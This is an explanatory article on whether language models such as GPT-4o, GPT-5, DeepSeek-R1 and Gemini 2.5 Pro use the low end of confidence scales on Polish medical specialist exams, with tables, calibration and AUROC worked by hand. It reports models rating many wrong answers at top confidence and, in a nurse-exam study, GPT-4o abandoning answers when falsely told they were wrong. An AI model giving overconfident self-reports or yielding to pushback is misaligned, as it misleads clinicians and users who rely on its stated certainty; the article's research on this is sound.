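# Do language models use the low end of a confidence scale on exam questions?

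## How a model is asked to rate its certainty

In published tests that use a five-point certainty scale, large language models get many exam questions wrong but almost never rate their certainty at 1 or 2, the two lowest points. On a Polish specialist exam in endocrinology, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 28 questions wrong and rated its certainty at 3 or higher on all of them.

Most tests of this kind come from medicine. Researchers take a professional exam with a public answer key, put the questions to a chatbot, and ask after each answer how sure it is. They want to know whether the model would pass, and whether a student or doctor could use its stated confidence (the certainty it reports in words or numbers) to decide which answers to trust. The tests that use a five-point scale mostly date from 2025 and used GPT-4o, GPT-5 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced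 all three, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### One question, from the exam rules to the answer key

Latkowska, Sawina and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Ability of the ChatGPT-5 Model*, ran the endocrinology exam between 11 and 13 August 2025 in the browser version of ChatGPT, with default settings. They used the spring 2025 session of the exam that Polish doctors sit to qualify as specialists. It has 120 questions, each with five options (A to E) and one correct answer, and the pass mark is 60%.

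The researchers first gave the model the exam regulations, including the rule that every question has a single correct option, and then asked the questions in Polish. The model answered A to question 7. When the researchers asked, "On a scale from one to five, how confident are you in this answer?", it replied 5. The official key, published by the Medical Examination Center in Łódź, gives B. The model answered B to question 6 with a confidence of 3, but the correct answer was E. It also gave a confidence of 3 for question 117, which it correctly answered D. The Center had withdrawn question 3 as inconsistent with current medical knowledge, and the model got 91 of the remaining 119 questions right.

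Each row holds three separate facts: the letter the model chose, whether that letter matches the key, and the rating. The model supplies the letter and the rating. Correctness comes from the researchers' comparison with the key, which the model does not have in front of it when it writes the rating. (It may have met the questions in training, since the exam was already public. Latkowska and colleagues mention that such an overlap could have inflated the score.)

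Two details of the procedure affect how far a single rating can be trusted. The researchers asked each question once, and they note that asking again could produce a different result because the model's output varies from run to run. They also asked all the questions in one conversation, so earlier answers and ratings could have influenced later ones. A long run of 4s and 5s, for example, might well make another 4 or 5 more likely. The study didn't include a comparison with fresh conversations, so its results can't show whether this happened.

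### What the five labels mean

Latkowska and colleagues define the ratings as follows:

- 1: no confidence
- 2: low confidence
- 3: moderate confidence
- 4: high confidence
- 5: complete confidence

Ratings 1 and 2 are the low end of the scale. The labels don't come with probabilities, so a 4 could mean 75% or 95%. A model guessing blindly among five options could fairly answer 1 and still be right 20% of the time. "Complete confidence", taken literally, leaves no room for error. The rating question, as the researchers quote it, gives only the numbers one to five, without the labels.

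Other groups changed the wording a little. Kowalczyk, Loson-Kawalec and colleagues (*Comparison of GPT-5 Responses With the Official Results*, 2025) put nearly the same question to GPT-5 on a child and adolescent psychiatry exam. Loson-Kawalec, Kowalczyk and colleagues (*Performance of the ChatGPT-5 Language Model in Solving a Specialty Examination*, 2025) used the same five levels on an exam in balneology, the medical use of mineral waters and mud. Sławińska, Jasiński and colleagues (*Performance of the ChatGPT-4o Language Model in Solving the Ophthalmology Specialization Exam*, 2025) kept the labels but asked in the past tense how confident the model had been.

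Błecha, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) changed the wording further in *Performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in the Polish Infectious Diseases Specialty Exam*. They asked how confident the model felt "about the question", which is not quite the same as confidence in the answer. Their labels were "unsure", "not very sure", "almost sure", "very sure" and "completely sure". A 3 therefore means "almost sure", which is much stronger than "moderate confidence", so 3s from different studies are not interchangeable. There were no ratings of 1 or 2 with either the change of tense or the change of labels.

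Other studies use scales with more than five points. On a gastroenterology exam from the same family of Polish exams, *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* used a scale from 0 to 10. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) asked nine models for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 in the same message, instead of asking for the rating in a follow-up. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* also used 0 to 100, but in two steps. Its models included GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

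### The rating is more generated text

A language model writes its confidence rating the same way it writes its answer, one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words, or single letters and digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. On question 7, this process produced the answer A and then the rating 5. The procedure has no separate step that measures the model's certainty, and it does not require the 5 to reflect the probability computed for the A.

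A token probability is the probability a model assigns to the word or letter it outputs. Suppose a model puts 0.55 on the letter A and spreads the other 0.45 over B, C, D and E. It may print "A" and then, when asked how certain it is, print "5". The user sees the "A" and the "5" but not the 0.55. Bentegeac and colleagues could record token probabilities because they used the models through a programming interface that exposes them. They had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models, whose interfaces did not offer token probabilities at the time.

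Token probability is also limited, because it measures how likely the next piece of text is, while the person asking wants to know whether a claim is true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the ones before but the claim is false. The problem is smaller on a multiple-choice exam, because a single letter stands for the whole answer.

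A model's confidence rating sometimes carries information about how likely its answer is to be right. This has to be measured, because the rating may instead reproduce the way people write about being sure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that stated scores seemed to imitate language in the training text more than they reflected real uncertainty.

### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

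Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and it doesn't depend on the confidence ratings. For example, if two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right, both have an accuracy of 80%, even if their ratings differ.

| | Rated 5 and right | Rated 5 and wrong | Rated 2 and right | Rated 2 and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 70 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

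Both models are 80% accurate. But a teacher who rechecks the 25 answers that Model B rated 2 will find 15 of its 20 mistakes. Model A's ratings don't help the teacher choose which answers to recheck, and 25 picked at random would include about five mistakes. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Model B has a fair amount of it, while Model A has none.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it marks "80%" should be right. Suppose Model A drops the five-point scale and writes "80%" beside every answer. It is now perfectly calibrated, because 80% of its answers are right, but the teacher still can't tell which 20 are wrong. Now suppose Model B writes "99%" where it had put 5 and "90%" where it had put 2. Its discrimination is unchanged, but its calibration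 is poor, because only 40% of the answers marked "90%" are right.

Xiong and colleagues found a case close to Model A when they had GPT-4 reason step by step through a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence on every problem. The gap between confidence and accuracy was only 6.4 percentage points, which looks like good calibration, but because the ratings were all the same, they could not help a reader find the wrong answers.

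The five-point scale can be used to test discrimination, which requires only that the ratings run in order from low to high. Calibration can't be tested directly until someone decides what probability a 4 stands for, because the labels in the exam studies don't specify one.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers began having models judge their own answers a few years before the exam studies, using models several generations behind today's. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach phrases such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence" to its answers on mathematics problems. The phrases corresponded to well-calibrated probabilities and stayed moderately well calibrated when the type of problem changed. The researchers report that no one had previously shown this for a model describing its own answers in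 ordinary language. The result is evidence that a stated rating can be more than imitation, at least after a model is trained to give one.

A few weeks later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic took a different approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They let a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and that answer again with two options, (A) True and (B) False. They measured the token probability that the model gave the option "True" rather than asking it for a rating. With no worked examples in the prompt, this probability tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated. It improved with examples, and the answers that their largest model scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. They also tried having a model state in words, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, how confidently it could answer a question,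 but they saw no major gains and moved to a numerical output added to the model.

Researchers returned to asking models for their confidence in 2023, partly because the leading commercial chatbots often gave users only text. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) prompted models trained with human feedback to write out their confidence. In several closed commercial models, the written probabilities were better calibrated than the token probabilities, while an open Llama 2 model gave mixed results. Calibration sometimes changed drastically depending on whether the prompts asked for the answer and confidence together or in two stages. This matters when comparing the Polish exam studies, which used two stages, with the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, which used a single message.

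Xiong and colleagues then compared a wider range of prompts on five models. Their plainest prompt told the model to read the question and give an answer and its confidence in that answer. One variant asked in a separate chat session how likely the proposed answer was to be correct, on the theory that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. With the plain prompt, most of the stated values fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The pattern behind the missing 1s and 2s was therefore already present in older models using a percentage scale.

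### Why the low end matters

People use the lower part of a confidence scale when they are wrong. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* compared human participants with GPT-4, now an old model, on three kinds of question. Depending on the kind of question, average confidence on wrong answers was between 36% and 57% for the humans and between 85% and 99% for GPT-4. Someone used to human colleagues will expect some hesitation with a bad answer, and may be reassured when a model shows none.

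A rule for checking answers can rest on the same expectation. Kowalczyk and colleagues sensibly advise readers to treat "low confidence" answers as a signal for further research, but this would have flagged nothing on their own psychiatry exam, where GPT-5 gave only 4s and 5s and got about two dozen questions wrong. Likewise, a hospital that sent every endocrinology answer rated 1 or 2 to a specialist would have sent none and missed all 28 mistakes. Rechecking everything rated below 5 would flag some answers, but the value of that rule would depend on whether the 4s contain more mistakes than the 5s.

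## How often models choose the low ratings

Eight papers on Polish specialist exams list a model's five-point confidence rating for every question. Only nine of the 1,074 ratings are a 1 or a 2. All nine came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, eight of them on a single exam. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 gave 835 of the ratings, none below 3, although they got 210 questions wrong between them. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models from 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these counts may not apply to current models.

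Five of the papers also appear in the previous section: Latkowska and colleagues on endocrinology, Kowalczyk and colleagues on child and adolescent psychiatry, Loson-Kawalec and colleagues on balneology, Sławińska and colleagues on ophthalmology, and Błecha and colleagues, who tested two models, on infectious diseases. The vascular surgery ratings come from *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance* (Loson-Kawalec, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025). *Assessment of the Efficacy of the Google Gemini 2.5 Pro Model* (Boczkowski, Dolata and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the paediatric surgery exam, and *The Effectiveness of the Multimodal Language Model, Google Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Wielochowska, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the gynaecology and obstetrics exam.

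| Model | Exam | Tested | Questions | Wrong | Rated 5 | Rated 4 | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Infectious diseases | April 2025 | 119 | 34 | 109 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Infectious diseases | April 2025 | 119 | 31 | 14 | 104 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Ophthalmology | June 2025 | 120 | 25 | 82 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Vascular surgery | August 2025 | 120 | 33 | 117 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
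| GPT-5 | Endocrinology | August 2025 | 119 | 28 | 78 | 39 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Child psychiatry | August 2025 | 120 | 24 | 114 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Balneology | not stated | 118 | 35 | 81 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Paediatric surgery | August 2025 | 120 | 14 to 17 | 68 | 28 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Obstetrics | not stated | 119 | 4 | 74 | 36 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The rating columns are sums of the rows in each paper's question table. "Wrong" means that the model's answer letter differs from the official one. The counts exclude questions the exam centre withdrew. Where a paper gives no test date, the range is based on model release and publication dates. The balneology test took place between 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and 15 November, when the paper was published. The obstetrics test took place between late March and late October.

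*GPT-4o vs. Human Candidates* (Jaworski, Jasiński and colleagues, 2024) is an older study of the same kind. It gave GPT-4o the Polish final dentistry exam in August 2024 and asked for a rating from 1 to 5 after each question. The model got 58 of 199 questions wrong. The paper compares the ratings of right and wrong answers in a chart but doesn't state how often the model gave each rating, so the study can't go in the table.

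### Each model has a usual rating

The infectious diseases exam is the only one in the table that two models took, and they made nearly the same number of mistakes on it. GPT-4o gave a 5 ("completely sure") on 109 of the 119 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a 4 ("very sure") on 104, so both mostly chose ratings near the top of the scale that Błecha and colleagues used. But someone who rechecked every answer rated below 5 would have had 10 to review from GPT-4o and 105 from DeepSeek-R1.

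The same model's ratings also vary from one exam to the next. GPT-4o gave eighteen 3s in ophthalmology and none in vascular surgery, although it got more questions wrong in vascular surgery. GPT-5 gave thirty-nine 4s in endocrinology, where it got 28 questions wrong, and six in child psychiatry, where it got 24 wrong. So the number of mistakes explains little of the difference. The subject, small differences in how the researchers put the question, or variation between chats might explain some of it. Nobody ran the same exam twice with the same model, so the studies can't separate these possible causes.

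The models rarely chose even the middle rating, 3. The nine runs contain 45 ratings of 3, and 34 of them come from two runs, GPT-4o in ophthalmology and Gemini in paediatric surgery. In four runs, the lowest rating the model gave was a 4, which is usually labelled "high confidence".

A wrong answer doesn't always deserve a low rating. A well-prepared candidate can have good reasons for choosing B when the key gives C, and "high confidence" would then be an honest rating. Some of the 210 mistakes are surely of this kind, but it's hard to believe that all of them are. The questions had five options and covered narrow medical specialties, and the models missed between a fifth and just under a third of them. One would expect at least a few of the answers to have been close to guesses, which "no confidence" and "low confidence" are meant for.

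### Gemini 2.5 Pro in paediatric surgery

The paediatric surgery run is the clear exception. Boczkowski and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in Polish between 20 and 24 August 2025, using one fixed prompt to ask for the best of five options without an explanation. After each question, they asked for a rating on the five-point scale. Gemini gave six 2s and two 1s, spread over the exam from question 21 to question 107. Six of these eight ratings were on wrong answers.

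So a language model of that generation could give low ratings on exam questions, under much the same procedure in which the others gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. The result also rules out the possibility that the others gave no 1s or 2s because the Polish procedure itself prevents models from doing so.

The only low rating in the obstetrics run is probably a misprint. The question table shows a 1 for question 101, which Gemini answered correctly. In a second table, Wielochowska and colleagues list only the answers that Gemini rated 4 or 5, and they count thirty-six 4s and seventy-five 5s. Together with the eight 3s in the question table, these account for all 119 questions on the exam, which leaves none rated 1. The second table also has seventy-four 5s on correct answers, while the question table has seventy-three. Changing the 1 on question 101 to a 5 makes the two tables agree exactly. If the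 1 is a misprint, all of the low ratings in the eight papers come from one other run, and the count is eight in 1,074.

Few of Gemini's obstetrics answers warranted a low confidence rating, since it got 115 of 119 questions right. The best score among the 111 doctors taking the exam for the first time was 109.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may be more likely than the other models to give low ratings, or the paediatric surgery run may have been unusual. The prompts also differed slightly. In obstetrics, Wielochowska and colleagues told Gemini in the prompt that 1 "is no confidence" and 5 "means full confidence", whereas the questions quoted in the GPT-5 papers give only the numbers. A model that has read what a 1 means might be more likely to choose it. But if that wording mattered much, the obstetrics run should have more low ratings than one doubtful 1.

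The best way to compare the two companies' models is to give them the same exam under the same procedure. Kowalczyk, Loson-Kawalec and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparative Performance of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5*, running the spring 2025 diabetology exam between 14 and 16 October 2025. Of the 117 questions that counted, GPT-5 got 25 wrong and Gemini 2.5 got 37 wrong. After every answer, each model rated its confidence from 1 (complete uncertainty) to 5 (absolute certainty). The paper reports only the average ratings, which were 5 for GPT-5 and 4.957 for Gemini.

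In paediatric surgery, Gemini made 14 to 17 mistakes and its ratings averaged 4.28. In diabetology, it made more than twice as many mistakes, but its average rating was close to the maximum and it gave almost no low ratings. The diabetology paper identifies the model only as "Gemini 2.5", so it may be a different variant. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat the eight low ratings in surgery as a consistent trait of Gemini.

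### What a mean rating hides

An average can sometimes limit how many low ratings were possible. Gemini's 117 diabetology ratings averaged 4.957, so they add up to 580, five points less than if every rating had been 5. A rating of 2 lowers the total by three points and a 1 lowers it by four, so two such ratings would lower it by at least six. Gemini therefore gave at most one rating of 1 or 2.

The model may well have given no low ratings. With 5s for the rest, the same average could come from five 4s, three 4s and a 3, or one 4 and two 3s. It could also come from a 2 with either two 4s or a 3, or from a 1 and a 4. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread, would have narrowed this down, because it would be about 0.2 for five 4s and almost 0.4 for a 1 and a 4. The table's caption mentions standard deviations, but the table contains only the two means.

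The paper reports GPT-5's average rating as "5". If that figure is rounded to three decimals, as Gemini's is, GPT-5 rated all 117 answers 5, including the 25 it got wrong, because a single 4 would have lowered the average to 4.991. But if it is rounded to a whole number, the average could be as low as 4.5, and GPT-5 may have given some lower ratings.

This arithmetic is useful only when the average is close to the maximum, as it is here. The number of 1s and 2s can be at most a third of the total shortfall in points. DeepSeek-R1's ratings on the infectious diseases exam average 4.11, which is 106 points short of the maximum over 119 questions. That average would allow up to 35 low ratings, but the model gave none. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from its many 4s.

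| Run | Mean rating | Most 1s and 2s the mean allows | 1s and 2s in the question table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, infectious diseases | 4.11 | 35 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, paediatric surgery | 4.28 | 28 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, ophthalmology | 4.53 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5, child psychiatry | 4.95 | 2 | 0 |

Gemini was the only one of the four models to use the low end of the scale, even though DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest mean confidence rating. Finding out whether a model ever reports low confidence therefore requires the count at each rating.

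Verbal summaries can mislead in the same way. Several of the papers report "lower" confidence on wrong answers, and someone who reads only the summaries could easily assume, wrongly, that this means a scatter of 1s and 2s. In the child psychiatry exam, the "lower ratings" that Kowalczyk and colleagues describe are six 4s. Sławińska and colleagues write that "lower confidence values dominated in incorrect answers" in ophthalmology, but their question table shows a rating of 5 for 17 of the 25 wrong answers.

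### How to read a zero

GPT-5 gave no low rating in 357 answers across three exams. This limits how common low ratings could probably be, but it doesn't rule them out, because a rare event can fail to occur in 357 tries.

GPT-5 gave no 1s or 2s in 357 answers. Suppose each answer independently had the same chance p of getting a 1 or a 2. The chance of seeing no low ratings in 357 answers would then be (1 − p)^357. That chance is almost zero if p is 5%, and it reaches 5% if p is 0.84%. Statisticians call 0.84% the 95% upper bound on p, because a higher rate would produce no low ratings less than one time in twenty.

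The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of answers, and 3/357 also gives 0.84%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.) GPT-4o gave no low ratings in 359 answers, so its bound is almost the same. DeepSeek-R1 took only one exam and gave no low ratings in 119 answers, which puts its upper bound at about 2.5%. If the diabetology average does mean that GPT-5 rated every answer 5, then GPT-5 gave no low ratings in 474 answers and its bound falls to about 0.6%. Gemini gave eight low ratings in 120 surgery questions, a rate of 6.7%, which is about eight times GPT-5's 0.84% bound. If the answers were independent, chance alone would not easily explain the difference between the two models.

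For someone hoping to use low ratings to find mistakes, the wrong answers matter most. GPT-5 got 87 questions wrong on the three exams and gave none of those answers a low rating. The rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/87, or about 3.4%, on the rate of low ratings among its wrong answers, which is roughly one mistake in thirty.

These bounds all assume that the ratings are independent. That is doubtful for at least the endocrinology exam, which put all the questions in a single chat, so earlier ratings could influence later ones.

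The published ratings do bunch together. The most striking case is GPT-4o on the infectious diseases exam. It gave ten 4s, all of them within the first 36 questions. From question 37 to the end it gave 83 ratings in a row, and every one was a 5. If the ten 4s had fallen at random among the 119 ratings, the chance of all of them landing in the first 36 would be about two in a million. An exam that opened with its hardest material could produce something similar. But GPT-4o got 22 of those last 83 questions wrong, or 27%, compared with 12 of the first 36, or 33%. The questions became only slightly easier for it, if at all, while its reported doubt disappeared completely. It looks as if the model settled into a habit. (Błecha and colleagues don't say whether they kept to one chat.)

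GPT-5's balneology ratings also cluster, and there the questions may be the reason. Its first sixteen ratings are all 5s. It then gave a 4 on 16 of the 21 questions that counted between questions 23 and 44, but on only two of the next 26. It got 10 of those 21 questions wrong, well above its error rate for the whole exam, so it may have lowered its ratings because the topics were harder.

Which explanation is right hardly matters for the upper bound. If answers in the same batch resemble each other, 357 answers contain less information than 357 independent ones. Survey researchers usually correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers in each batch and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same batch. With a correlation of only 0.05, three exams of about 119 questions would contain as much information as about 52 independent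 answers, and the upper bound would rise from 0.84% to roughly 6%. The value 0.05 is only an illustration, because ρ can't be estimated for an event that never occurred.

The most cautious approach is to treat each exam as a single trial. GPT-5 then has three trials, none with a low rating, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new exam would contain at least one low rating is 63%. This approach is surely too cautious, since ratings within an exam do vary with the question. But it explains how Gemini could give eight low ratings in one exam and at most one in another, and why a few exams, even long ones, are fairly weak evidence about the next.

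A result of zero also applies only to the kind of questions that produced it. GPT-5 got between 70% and 80% of these questions right. It might have used the low end more on material it hardly knew, and the results from the three exams can't rule this out. The bounds don't apply to the models that have replaced GPT-5 either.

### Scales with ten points

The models may have avoided 1 and 2 because a five-point scale has only two ratings below "moderate". Two studies with longer scales provide some evidence on this, though neither was designed to compare scales.

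Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, gave both models all 120 questions of the gastroenterology exam in August 2025 and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 (no confidence) to 10 (maximum confidence). Each model answered in a single chat of its own, and GPT-5 had its "Thinking" feature on, which makes it reason longer before answering. GPT-4o's lowest rating was 8, which it gave eight times, and its other 112 ratings were 9s and 10s. GPT-5 gave two 7s and eleven 8s, and the rest of its ratings were 9s and 10s.

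On the scale from 0 to 10, GPT-5 never gave a rating below 7, and GPT-4o never gave one below 8. Neither model used the midpoint, 5, although both had at least occasionally used the corresponding rating, 3, on the five-point scale in other exams.

Two of the gastroenterology questions make a small test of their own. The exam centre withdrew questions 47 and 54 after the exam because of concerns about their clarity, but Jaworski and colleagues kept them in, since a candidate on the day would have had to answer them. Both models rated their answer to question 47 at 10 and their answer to question 54 at 8. A question may be clear enough to answer and still fail a review, so one shouldn't make too much of this. But a 10 on an item that the examiners themselves found unclear is not what a careful candidate would report. (The paper counts both questions as mistakes. Without them, GPT-4o made 16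 and GPT-5 made 14, instead of the published 18 and 16.)

In the second study, *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave 237 questions from the 2024 exam to four models in March 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Sider Fusion. Sider Fusion is part of a browser extension and passes each question to one of several smaller models. In the part of the study that collected ratings, the model had to explain why each option was right or wrong, choose one, and then rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

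Xu and colleagues opened a new chat for every question, so no model could copy its own earlier ratings, which is the main worry about the Polish studies. They called ratings of 8 or more "high" confidence and everything else "low". They published how many answers were in each group, but not how many received each rating.

| Model | Exam | Answers | Rated below 8 | Wrong | Wrong and rated below 8 |
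|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gastroenterology | 120 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Gastroenterology | 120 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Chinese nurse exam | 237 | 5 | 71 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Chinese nurse exam | 237 | 3 | 32 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chinese nurse exam | 237 | 5 | 35 | 2 |
| Sider Fusion | Chinese nurse exam | 237 | 15 | 86 | 10 |

In the nurse exam, the four models gave 28 of their 948 answers (3%) a rating below 8. They rated 206 of their 224 wrong answers 8 or higher. Because the results are split only at 8, the 28 lower ratings could all be 7s, or some could be 1s. Even if all 28 were 1s, GPT-4o would have given a 1 to only 2% of its answers, and Sider Fusion, the least accurate of the four, to 6%.

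Ratings stayed high when each question was asked in a fresh chat, so one long conversation can't be the only reason for the high ratings. It may still partly explain why some of the Polish runs are so uniform.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models would keep their answers when challenged. They told each model that its answer was incorrect, whether or not it was, and asked it to try again. GPT-4o changed 85 of its 237 answers at the first challenge. It had rated only five of the 237 below 8, so at least 80 of the changed answers had ratings of 8, 9 or 10. Chatbots often give in when a user objects, so a changed answer is weak evidence of doubt that the rating didn't show. But the result does suggest that a high rating from GPT-4o didn't mean it would keep its answer when challenged. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies and in the five-point tests.

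### How solid the counts are

The eight papers in the main table are not fully independent of one another. All appeared in the journal Cureus, and the same five people (Dadynska, Dolata, Kowalczyk, Loson-Kawalec and Sawina) co-wrote six of them. Ada Latkowska co-wrote the other two and four of those six. The papers use almost the same method, so their counts are easy to compare, but a flaw in the method would affect all of them. The nurse exam result is the only one here from a separate team, and it points the same way, with a different scale and a coarser count.

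Each model answered each question once, so the results don't show how much answers vary between runs. The nurse exam gives a rough idea of that variation, because Xu and colleagues put every question to every model twice, first asking only for an answer and then also for an explanation of each option. GPT-4o chose the same letter both times on 166 of 237 questions (70%), and DeepSeek V3, the most consistent model, did so on 87%. The change of prompt probably explains some of the changed answers. No study asked for the rating twice, so nobody knows whether a second run in paediatric surgery would have produced eight low ratings again or a very different number.

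The Polish studies used only Polish, which several of the papers list as a limitation because the models learned mostly from English text. The language could affect accuracy, and it could also affect the ratings if the Polish words for degrees of confidence suggest different numbers from the English ones. High ratings are unlikely to be peculiar to Polish, since results on a Chinese exam were similar, but none of these studies asked the same questions in two languages.

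Some of the printed numbers are also plainly wrong. The child psychiatry paper reports 23 wrong answers where its question table has 24, the vascular surgery paper reports 32 where its table has 33, and the ophthalmology paper gives 26 in the text and 25 in the table. The abstract of the infectious diseases paper gives the number of questions as 199 instead of 119. In the diabetology paper, the table that compares the two models question by question adds up to 115 answers instead of the exam's 117.

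The paediatric surgery paper has the largest discrepancy, and it is also the paper with the low ratings. Its text reports 17 wrong answers, but comparing the model's letters with the official ones gives 14, because questions 67, 87 and 102 are marked wrong although their letters match in the table. The table that splits the exam into clinical and general questions gives 12. Either the letters or the marks must contain mistakes. Gemini rated all three disputed answers 3, so they don't affect its eight low ratings or how many of those fell on wrong answers. The only misprint that seems to affect the low end of the scale is the single 1 in obstetrics.

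## Whether the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones

A model's ratings could be accurate even if none of them are low. GPT-5 got 76% of the 119 endocrinology questions right. A model could reach that score by having a 76% chance of being right on every question, and it should then give every answer the same fairly high rating, never a 1 or 2. Another model could reach it by having a 100% chance of being right on 70% of the questions and guessing at random among five options on the rest, since a fifth of the guesses would be right, which adds 6 percentage points. That model should rate its guesses, about 36 of the 119 answers, at 1. So we can't tell from the exam score alone how many low ratings to expect.

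Wrong answers rated 5 are stronger evidence. Neither of these imagined models should ever rate a wrong answer 5, but GPT-5 did so for 13 of its 28 wrong answers in endocrinology and 19 of its 35 in balneology. The ratings may still be useful, depending on how often the answers at each rating are correct.

### Accuracy at each rating

| Exam | Rating | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
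| Balneology | 5 | 81 | 62 | 19 | 77% |
| Balneology | 4 | 37 | 21 | 16 | 57% |
| Endocrinology | 5 | 78 | 65 | 13 | 83% |
| Endocrinology | 4 | 39 | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Endocrinology | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Loson-Kawalec and colleagues report the balneology counts. The endocrinology counts are totals from the question table in Latkowska and colleagues. Both studies tested GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since replaced.

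On both exams, an answer rated 4 was about twice as likely to be wrong as an answer rated 5, so the ratings carry some information. But most of the answers rated 4 were right, and so many answers were rated 5 that they included about half of all the mistakes.

The ratings of GPT-4o, an older model, did not separate right answers from wrong ones in ophthalmology. In the question table that Sławińska and colleagues published, 17 of the 82 answers rated 5 were wrong (21%), as were 8 of the 38 rated lower (also 21%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's few low ratings in paediatric surgery were more useful, because most of them were for wrong answers.

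### Working out AUROC by hand

AUROC measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer is rated higher than every wrong one.

In balneology GPT-5 gave 83 right answers and 35 wrong ones, which makes 83 × 35 = 2,905 possible pairs. They fall into three groups:

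- The right answer has the higher rating (5 against 4): 62 × 16 = 992 pairs.
- The ratings are equal: 62 × 19 + 21 × 16 = 1,514 pairs.
- The right answer has the lower rating (4 against 5): 21 × 19 = 399 pairs.

Half of 1,514 is 757, so the AUROC is (992 + 757) / 2,905, or 0.60.

Endocrinology has 91 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which make 91 × 28 = 2,548 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 65 × 15 + 25 × 1 = 1,000 of them, because a right answer rated 5 is above the fourteen wrong 4s and the wrong 3, and one rated 4 is above only the wrong 3. The ratings are equal in 65 × 13 + 25 × 14 + 1 × 1 = 1,196 pairs, and each of these counts as half. The AUROC is (1,000 + 598) / 2,548, or 0.63. Latkowska and colleagues report a Mann-Whitney U of 950, which counts the pairs where the wrong answer has the higher rating plus half the ties, and 1 − 950/2,548 is also 0.63.

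In about half of the pairs on each exam, the right and wrong answers had the same rating, which pulls the result towards 0.5. When the ratings differed, the right answer had the higher one 71% of the time in balneology and 74% in endocrinology.

Bunching at the top can also limit the AUROC, however well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5 gave only six ratings below 5 on the child psychiatry exam, where it made 24 mistakes. At best, all six were on wrong answers. The other 18 mistakes would still tie with every right answer, and the AUROC would be 6/24 + ½ × 18/24, or 0.63. For GPT-4o in vascular surgery, with three ratings below 5 and 33 mistakes, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.55.

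### Significant but weak

Both GPT-5 papers report a statistically significant link between confidence and correctness, with p = 0.029 in balneology and p = 0.017 in endocrinology. Loson-Kawalec and colleagues conclude that confidence ratings could help people judge how reliable an answer is. An AUROC of 0.60 means the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones only weakly. This is compatible with a statistically significant link, because a p-value doesn't measure how strong the link is.

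A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the ratings had nothing to do with correctness. It gets smaller when the link is stronger, but also when there are more questions, so ratings that are hardly useful can still have a tiny p-value. If the balneology exam were ten times as long, with the same proportions in every cell of the table, the AUROC would stay at 0.60, while the p-value would drop from 0.029 to about five in a trillion.

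The AUROCs are also imprecise because the exams are short. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.70 in balneology and 0.52 to 0.73 in endocrinology. GPT-5's ratings probably separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance on these exams, but the signal could be anywhere from very weak to modest.

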